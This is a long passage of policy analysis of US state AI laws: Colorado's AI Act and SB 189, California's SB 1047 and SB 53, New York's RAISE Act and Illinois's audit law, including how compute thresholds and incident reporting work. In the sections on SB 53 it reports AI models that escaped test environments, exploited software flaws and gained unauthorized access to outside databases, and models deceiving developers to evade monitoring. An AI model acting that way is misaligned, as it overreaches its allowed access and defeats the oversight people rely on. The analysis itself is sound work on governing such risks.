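In April 2026, xAI sued, arguing among other things that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. The objection has some force. The act tied the term to existing discrimination law by defining it as unlawful differential treatment or impact, but it gave no numerical test. A landlord who found that screening software rejected more applicants from one group could not easily tell whether the difference was unlawful. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Attorney General Phil Weiser also said he would not enforce the act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

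Senators introduced SB 189, a replacement for the Colorado AI Act, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, much wider margins than in 2024. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

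Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the landlord has to post a notice that it uses such software. If the software materially influences a rejection, the landlord has 30 days to explain in plain language how it affected the decision. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs, the yearly assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

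Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and SB 189 makes it somewhat easier to use. It divides fault between the landlord and the software company according to what each did, and it voids contract terms that would shift liability for one company's discrimination onto the other. But SB 189 largely relies on rejected applicants to suspect discrimination, whereas the 2024 act would have made companies look for it. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 189, and until 2030 the office must usually offer companies 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time job.

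### Why the 2024 act did not cover frontier risks

The original act would not have helped against the attack on the power grid because it classified AI by the decisions people used it for, regardless of what the model could do. A simple scoring formula trained on old rental records could be "high-risk". Anthropic's flaw-finding model Mythos would not have been, unless someone used it for a decision such as which job applicants to interview. Even then, the employer would have had to prevent discrimination among the applicants, but nobody would have had to check whether the model could help an attacker shut down a power station.

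Several of the act's exemptions also left frontier risks uncovered. The act did not restrict research and testing before a system went on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. That makes sense for discrimination, because the system is not yet making decisions about real people, but thieves can steal a model before its release and a developer can lose control of it during testing. The act also exempted ordinary chatbots from the high-risk rules if nobody used them for consequential decisions and their terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content, though an attacker would presumably ignore such a ban.

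The bill first introduced in the Colorado General Assembly included a section on general-purpose models. It would have required developers to document how they trained and tested each model, record the results of an evaluation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Legislators removed the section before passage. The removal probably had little effect on catastrophic risk, because the section did not specify which dangers developers should test for or what they should do about a bad result. It also exempted most open-source models and models that companies were still using for research before release.

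The act required risk management programs, regular assessments and reports to a state official, which are also standard tools for frontier safety. Colorado could therefore have extended it to catastrophic risks by adding a new category of system and a new harm. The state would also have needed technical staff, which its consumer protection office would not have had, since the office planned for only two-fifths of a job under SB 189. One argument for broad laws is that they can create an institution that legislators can later give new tasks, though in Colorado the institution never got started.

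### Why legislators turned to narrower bills

The Associated Press report describes a general retreat from broad AI bills after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several. In March 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI similar to Colorado's law. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, opposed another, which failed in the state's House in 2024 and 2025. Texas legislators also started with a Colorado-style bill, then rewrote it as the list of bans that became TRAIGA.

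Connecticut then passed separate rules in 2026 on companion chatbots, employers' use of AI and labeling AI-made content. Employers only have to tell workers and job applicants that they are dealing with AI, which is a much smaller burden than a yearly assessment for bias.

A broad bill draws opposition from many industries at once. Colorado's 2024 act affected banks, insurers, hospitals, landlords, schools and employers, along with the companies that sold them software. It included special provisions for banks and insurers already under comparable rules, for some health care recommendations, and for systems that federal agencies had approved. Each exemption may have been reasonable, but together they show how many groups the sponsors had to satisfy. A chatbot law affects fewer companies, and few politicians want to oppose limits on chatbots discussing suicide with children.

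Federal policy gave legislators another reason to choose such subjects. The White House threatened states over AI laws in December 2025 but said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Even so, Florida's House refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's proposal on chatbots and parental control, and its speaker argued that President Trump wanted the federal government in charge of AI.

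The IAPP found that comprehensive AI bills had become scarcer, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills overall than in 2025. The shift away from comprehensive bills was not necessarily bad for frontier safety. Laws on frontier models are also targeted, and landlords and hospitals have little reason to oppose them, so legislators who give up on a single law covering all of AI may find a frontier law easier to pass. They would still have to write one deliberately, because laws on chatbots and fake images will not add up to a frontier law.

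### Whether narrow laws reach frontier models by accident

A law on one use of AI can affect how a company trains a model. State chatbot laws, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, regulate the "operators" of chatbots. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks companies could realistically comply with some of these laws only by changing the model during training or fine-tuning, the later stage that adjusts its behavior. He notes that a federal bill overriding state rules on AI development might therefore apply to these laws. Changes made to comply with a child safety law might also make frontier models safer in other ways.

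The effect is probably small. To comply, a company might train its model on thousands of conversations in which a child asks for sexual content, rewarding refusals. It could also leave the model alone and add a separate filter that blocks such answers. Neither measure would remove information about industrial control software from the model, and a chatbot law would not require the company to test for that information. The main benefit would be indirect, because the company would need staff who can test a model for harmful behavior, and they could later test it for other dangers if asked.

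TRAIGA comes closer, because it binds developers directly and mentions crime. But it only bans AI that a company builds or deploys with the aim of encouraging people to commit crimes. A developer that sells a general-purpose model for ordinary programming has no such aim, even if it knows the model could help an attacker. The act may be more useful for the information it gives officials. After a complaint about a violation, the Texas attorney general can demand details of a system's training data, known limitations and safeguards. That could reveal facts about a frontier model, but only if the complaint concerned one of the banned purposes.

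Of the four laws, Minnesota's comes closest to regulating what a model can do. It applies even if the provider intends no harm and no user has published a picture. People who can download an image model and run it themselves can also remove any separate filter, so the developer may have to limit the ability during training. A legislature could take the same approach to catastrophic risks, for example by forbidding companies to offer models that can write working attacks on power grid software.

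Such a ban would be much harder to design. Few people have a good reason to make nude pictures of strangers, but security teams need to find flaws in power grid software before attackers do. A flat ban would take this ability away from security teams as well as attackers. Legislators would have to decide who may use such a model, how well a developer must test it and who checks the results. None of the four laws addresses these questions.

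## California's frontier AI law, SB 53

California's legislature tried to settle some of these questions in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the capabilities of the most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies mainly on disclosure. New York and Illinois then adopted similar laws, and SB 53's definitions and omissions therefore matter beyond California.

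### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes its aim as keeping people from using such models to cause "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction.

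Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and, in the bill's words as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*, "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The developer would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Developers would also have faced a form of liability for such harms. The bill provided for a Board of Frontier Models and for yearly updates to its definition of covered models.

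The shutdown duty would have been most useful if a developer lost control of a model running on its own servers. It would have done little about a stolen copy or one that anyone could download. The testing duty and the limit on release would have mattered more for the attack on the power grid, because they would have applied before the attacker had access to the model.

According to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), the bill would have set a de facto national standard because there was no federal law, and the tech industry lobbied hard against it. OpenAI was among the opponents. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and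 that the bill might hold back useful innovation.

The point about smaller models was reasonable, but it supported a wider law, which would have burdened more companies. The law Newsom signed a year later also leaves out smaller models, though its findings state that they may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### How SB 53 became law

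After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), became the basis for SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, and it gives the state some means of checking those disclosures.

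Legislators removed or weakened several of the bill's stricter provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the final week, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. An earlier analysis by the same committee had explained that this date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded general-purpose models below the compute threshold. Anthropic supported the resulting bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

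Companies' duties under SB 53 began on January 1, 2026, although some sources say the law started in 2027. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no general start date, and its 2027 dates apply only to reports that state bodies must write. Most California bills take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 53*, and Newsom signed this one on September 29, 2025. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) also gives January 1, 2026, and the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, from September 2026, describes the law as having taken effect "this year".

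### Whom and what the law covers

SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training passes the 10^26 threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers includes affiliates' revenue and applies to the previous calendar year.

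The revenue test counts sales but not investment. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and almost no customers could train the most capable model in the world and still have only the lighter duties.

SB 53 applies the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds for catastrophic risk to a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable, the model must materially contribute to the harm, and it must do one of the following:

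- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

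This wording probably leaves out the attack on the regional grid, even though ABC News gave power outages as an example of what the frontier laws are meant to prevent. In the grid attack, a person of modest skill acts with a model's help. The law covers a model's expert help only for the listed weapons, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 would have covered both a model that carried out an attack on critical infrastructure and one that gave precise instructions for it.

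The definition is open to argument. A court might find no meaningful oversight if the attacker merely named the target and left everything else to the model. The legislature's findings also mention AI-enabled hacking as a malicious use, and courts must interpret the act liberally. But a developer that reads the definition closely could leave human-directed hacking out of its safety framework and have a good case that it had obeyed the law.

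### What developers must publish and report

The main duties differ in who has them and in who gets to see the result.

| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year | The public, with redactions |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | At or before release | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large frontier developers | At or before release | The public, with redactions |
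| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Warning of imminent danger from such an incident | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

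The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The developer must follow its own framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after the company has begun to apply it.

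The basic transparency report is little more than a product description, giving the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

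A company can use a model internally for months before selling it, for example to write its own software or run experiments. SB 53 does not treat this as a release, so no transparency report is due, even though theft and loss of control can both happen at this stage. Colorado's 2024 act mostly exempted models before release. SB 53 requires the developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, but can set its own schedule as long as it is reasonable. The bill originally would have made these assessments public. Few American AI laws regulate models before release, so this is one of SB 53's more useful parts.

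The duty to report incidents is narrow, covering only four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

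SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state that thieves have copied a frontier model from its servers if nobody has been hurt, even though a warning at that point could do the most good. The 24-hour rule doesn't cover such a theft because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Earlier versions of the bill were broader, but late amendments limited some categories to incidents that had caused harm.

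Employees may reveal some of what companies do not report. The law protects staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or is breaking the law. If such an employee is fired and shows that the disclosure contributed to the firing, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. The final amendments removed these protections for contractors. Employees outside safety work are covered only by California's general whistleblower law, which protects them if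 they report a violation.

### No standard, no audit and no power to stop a release

A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue line, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them, so the act sets no fine if they fail to report.

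The larger weakness is that SB 53 doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer has to describe how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but it can choose any threshold. It also has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but could presumably answer that it doesn't use any. New York and Illinois have gone further on audits.

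The act also doesn't let California stop a release. The transparency report is due no later than the release, so officials may first read about a model's risks on the day attackers get access to it. The attorney general can then seek a penalty if the company broke its own framework or made a false statement, but not if it honestly followed a weak framework.

This gives companies a reason to promise little, because the more a company promises in its framework, the more promises it can be penalized for breaking. The Federal Trade Commission has the same difficulty when it uses its power to punish deception to enforce privacy policies. Still, the duty to comply made voluntary promises enforceable, and the ban on misleading statements makes it riskier for a company to describe a test that it never ran. These gains are much larger for companies that had already written detailed frameworks than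 for those that had not.

### The first year of SB 53

Critics have faulted xAI's framework as bare, but it is hard to say whether a bare framework breaks the law, because the statute lists the subjects a framework must cover without saying how much detail each needs. The attorney general could easily challenge a framework that skipped a subject, but would find it much harder to challenge one that gave each subject a vague paragraph. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

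The attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. That could mean companies are complying or that the law requires too little of them. Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on incidents, and the attorney general must send one on whistleblowers. Both will contain only anonymized totals, so outsiders may learn how many reports came in but not which companies sent them.

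SB 53 faced a more serious test in 2026, when AI models began to break into other organizations' computer systems. Ziosi and colleagues describe models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake.

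SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident can exclude a model's escape from a test environment into another company's database. Loss of control counts only if someone is injured or killed, and the damage would probably be far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The escape might still qualify as deception of the developer, but only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer's controls and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that escaped through an existing security gap without deceiving its developer would not meet that test. The definition therefore excludes some of the best early evidence of danger, which SB 53 was supposed to give legislators.

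Newsom responded in September 2026 with an executive order directing state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. That month he also signed SB 813, which sets up certification for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law adds an audit requirement to SB 53, but they may help build the auditing industry, which legislators had thought too young to support such a requirement.

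The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and have a verified way to shut down their models. The state could order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

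The proposals would fill most of the gaps in SB 53, and in some respects they go further than SB 1047. But they are only recommendations, and SB 53 remains in force as enacted in 2025. An agency cannot impose duties like these without a statute, so the legislature would have to pass them, presumably over the same opposition that got audits removed from SB 53.

### Working out the compute threshold

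SB 53's provisions on released models apply only to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments it learns from). The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the model.

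Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold. However, developers now do a lot more training after this stage. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts problems in areas such as programming, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. If this later training takes another 7 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

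The statute's measure of training compute includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. Without that provision, a company could train a modest base model and then make it far more capable without coming under the law. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts. The statute does not specify whether those operations count, though including them seems the more natural reading.

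Models trained by two different companies are harder to classify. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 appears to make the result a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intended to use, enough computing to cross the threshold, and neither company used that much on its own. On that reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it. A court might avoid this result by attributing all the computing to the second company, but the law's wording does not clearly support that.

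### How many models are above the line

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI training, counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such counts depend partly on estimates, because developers often keep the figures secret. In December, in a rare statement from inside a company, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates were typically too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so SB 53's broader way of counting would not put those models above 10^26.

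SB 53 can still apply to Anthropic. "Most" suggests that some Claude models did cross the threshold, and one is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the duties depend on the individual model. The developer's framework must cover its frontier models, a transparency report is due for each new frontier model, and incident reports are required only for frontier models, though the law "encourages" them for others. Anthropic could therefore release a Claude model below the threshold without having to report on it under SB 53, even if that model was the best in the world at finding flaws in industrial software. It may well publish its test results anyway, as it did before the law existed.

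The whistleblower chapter uses the term "foundation model" where the rest of the act uses "frontier model", so a safety employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, whatever their size. The employee may therefore have legal protection for reporting a risk that the company has no duty to disclose.

The gap is likely to grow as training becomes more efficient. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, a top Anthropic model, may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that newer methods might get about three times as much out of the same computing. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match that model with about 10^26 operations, which is the law's threshold. The largest models will probably stay above it, since companies tend to use efficiency gains to build still more powerful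 models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has put leading models at around 10^27 operations. The threshold is therefore better at covering each company's largest model than every model that could help with a catastrophe.

SB 53 provides for updating its definitions, but the process is slow because the legislature must pass any change as a new law. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether outsiders can verify this, and whether the definitions match federal and international ones. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that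 power.

Kaplan's statement came six months too late for the public comment period, which closed on June 1, 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department can still take the statement into account in its first report. The statement is also strong evidence about outside checking, because if public estimates have been systematically wrong, regulators cannot rely on them to tell which models the law covers.

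### Lowering the line or regulating companies

The simplest fix would be a lower threshold. A threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, which the European Union already uses, would cover the example model before any reinforcement learning. Sacks objected to a proposed 10^25 threshold in November 2026, arguing that it could burden smaller developers and so favor richer laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). SB 53's revenue test would reduce that problem, since small companies would owe only the basic report and incident reports. It is harder to answer the objection that a lower threshold would also go out of date as training gets cheaper, and would meanwhile cover more models that pose little danger.

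Another option is to measure capability more directly. Kaplan discusses basing voluntary limits among laboratories on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss tracks ability more closely than the amount of computing used in training does, but it does not capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at programming. A legal threshold based on loss alone could therefore miss the training that makes a model good at hacking.

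A more basic change would be to regulate companies instead of models, an approach often called entity-based regulation. Such a law covers a developer because of its overall scale, such as its yearly spending on AI research, and applies to its work as a whole. Michigan's House Bill 4668 comes close. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and instead covers developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year and have a model that cost $5 million or more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to oversee "frontier AI companies", defined by the scale of their business and research in the state.

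This approach fits several frontier risks better than a count of operations does, because those risks come from how a company operates. Theft of a model depends on the company's security, and loss of control during internal use depends on what access the company gives its models and who monitors them. A company also knows its yearly spending well before it knows how much reinforcement learning a model will need, and officials can check spending against financial records. Under such a law, Anthropic's duties would not depend on whether a particular Claude model took 0.9 × 10^26 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

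The main objection, which Newsom raised against SB 1047, is that a law that covers only large companies will miss a small company that builds a dangerous model or removes the safeguards from an existing one. This gap grows as training gets cheaper. A spending test can also cover the wrong firms. A carmaker might spend billions on self-driving software that could never help anyone make a weapon, so the law would need to specify which research counts. Companies could try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting their work among partners, although SB 53's rule on affiliates shows one way to limit this. A company-based law must also specify which of a company's models need tests, unless it requires a catastrophic risk assessment for every minor product.

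The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, defends SB 53 for staying narrow but warns that if a dozen states define the frontier differently, developers will have to follow a dozen sets of rules. It wants states to align their definitions with national and international standards. The concern about cost is sensible, but the benefit of a shared definition depends on how good the definition is. If every state adopts the 10^26 threshold, none of their frontier AI laws will cover a model just below it.

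SB 53 already combines both approaches, because it covers developers partly by revenue and requires them to manage security and internal use. The least disruptive fix might be to keep the current test for which companies it covers, but extend their duties to any of their models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter already works much like this. The fix would still leave out companies that never cross the threshold, and it would not change the definition of catastrophic risk, which probably excludes the human-led attack on the grid whatever the size of the model.

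## The New York and Illinois frontier AI laws

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter frontier AI bill, which would have let the state ask a court to stop the release of a dangerous model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the final text closely follows California's. Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026 and added a yearly outside audit.

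### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost its stricter provisions in two stages. In May, Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described a draft that required yearly independent audits and protected employees who reported serious dangers. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill in June, so neither was lost in the later deal with Hochul.

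The June bill still went further than SB 53. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that committed a crime without meaningful human intervention. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

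Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments, S.8828, on March 27, 2026, which repealed the earlier text and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The new text differs from the June bill on nearly every important point.

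| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No limit |
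| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order to stop a violation | Attorney general can seek one | No provision |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

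Hochul's objection had some merit, because the June bill didn't define when a risk became unreasonable. But the amendments dropped that standard without adding a clearer one. Vagueness also doesn't explain why the amendments removed the provision on distilled models. Developers distill a model by training a smaller model on its outputs, and the smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The June bill covered a distilled copy of a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, which is a precise test. The final act covers the copy only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, which few distilled models are likely to need.

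The change to incident reporting may matter more. The June bill counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording could well have covered the 2026 break-ins by AI models, at least one of which fell outside SB 53. On its original schedule, the bill would have taken effect around March 2026. New York gave up this better definition of a reportable incident to match California's.

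The June bill might also have covered the attack on the power grid. It required the model to act without meaningful human intervention, which suggests that a human-led attack was outside its scope. However, its list of crimes included aiding and abetting, and it had a separate test for harm inflicted by a human, which required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in the harm and the human's conduct to be foreseeable and preventable. The attorney general could have used those clauses to argue that the bill covered a model that coached an attacker. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the final act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. The final act therefore probably excludes the human-led attack too.

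### What New York adds

The amended act is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This will help officials respond faster, but only to the same four narrow kinds of incident.

New York also creates an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must pay the office's costs. The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider requiring more reporting or publication, such as follow-up information after an incident. It probably could not require audits or delay a release by rule, because the act contains no such requirements.

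The office could, however, make vague safety frameworks easier to challenge by issuing a rule that explains how much detail is enough. Morrison Foerster calls the framework duties in California and New York identical, but New York's text requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years, in which a privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This resembles a license, but filing under the act doesn't depend on whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year of daily penalties comes to $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

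On whistleblowers, New York is weaker than California, since its act contains no protection for employees who report dangers.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 includes both provisions that New York's legislators removed in 2025. It protects safety employees much as California does, and it is the first state law to require an outside audit of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* found no equivalent audit requirement in California or New York.

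The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must have filed a disclosure statement similar to New York's. The duty to publish a safety framework and the duty to hire an auditor both start a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit then works as follows:

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
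2. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require it to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
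4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The same limits apply to violations of the law's other main duties, and only the attorney general can sue.

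The Illinois audit checks whether a company kept the promises in its framework, but the company decides what to promise. If a company promises to test every new model for its ability to attack industrial control systems, and staff skip the test before a rushed release, the auditor should find out. But if the company leaves attacks led by humans out of its framework, it can pass the audit without ever testing for them.

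Critics also doubt that auditors will be independent. Josephine Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that a developer has leverage over an assessor's findings if it pays the assessor and decides whether to hire it again. Her examples include Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also consulting for it, and Boeing, whose own employees did some of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Schwab writes about New York, but her objection also applies to the Illinois audit. Illinois bans financial interests between developer and auditor but doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services.

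The audit standards are also vague. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards for company accounts, but nobody has yet agreed on equivalents for frontier AI safety, and the act's main sections do not give any state agency the power to write them. New York has an office that can make rules, but its law does not require an audit.

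One reply is that public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. Illinois requires AI auditors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and a lead auditor must sign the report. Waiting for a system of approved auditors could also delay audits for years. These are good reasons to begin with an imperfect audit. The comparison with public companies is a weaker argument for leaving the audit imperfect, because Congress created a board to inspect those companies' auditors after Enron collapsed.

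Schwab accepts that developers could choose their own assessors for a transitional period, perhaps 18 months. A New York bill introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, takes a similar approach (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require yearly outside verification and let developers choose the verifier until the end of 2028. After that, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state office. The office could also bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with frontier developers for a time.

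The Gounardes bill would also let officials inspect the verifier's full report, whereas the Illinois act entitles them only to a copy with any redactions the developer is allowed to make. One of the federal proposals is for federally licensed auditors.
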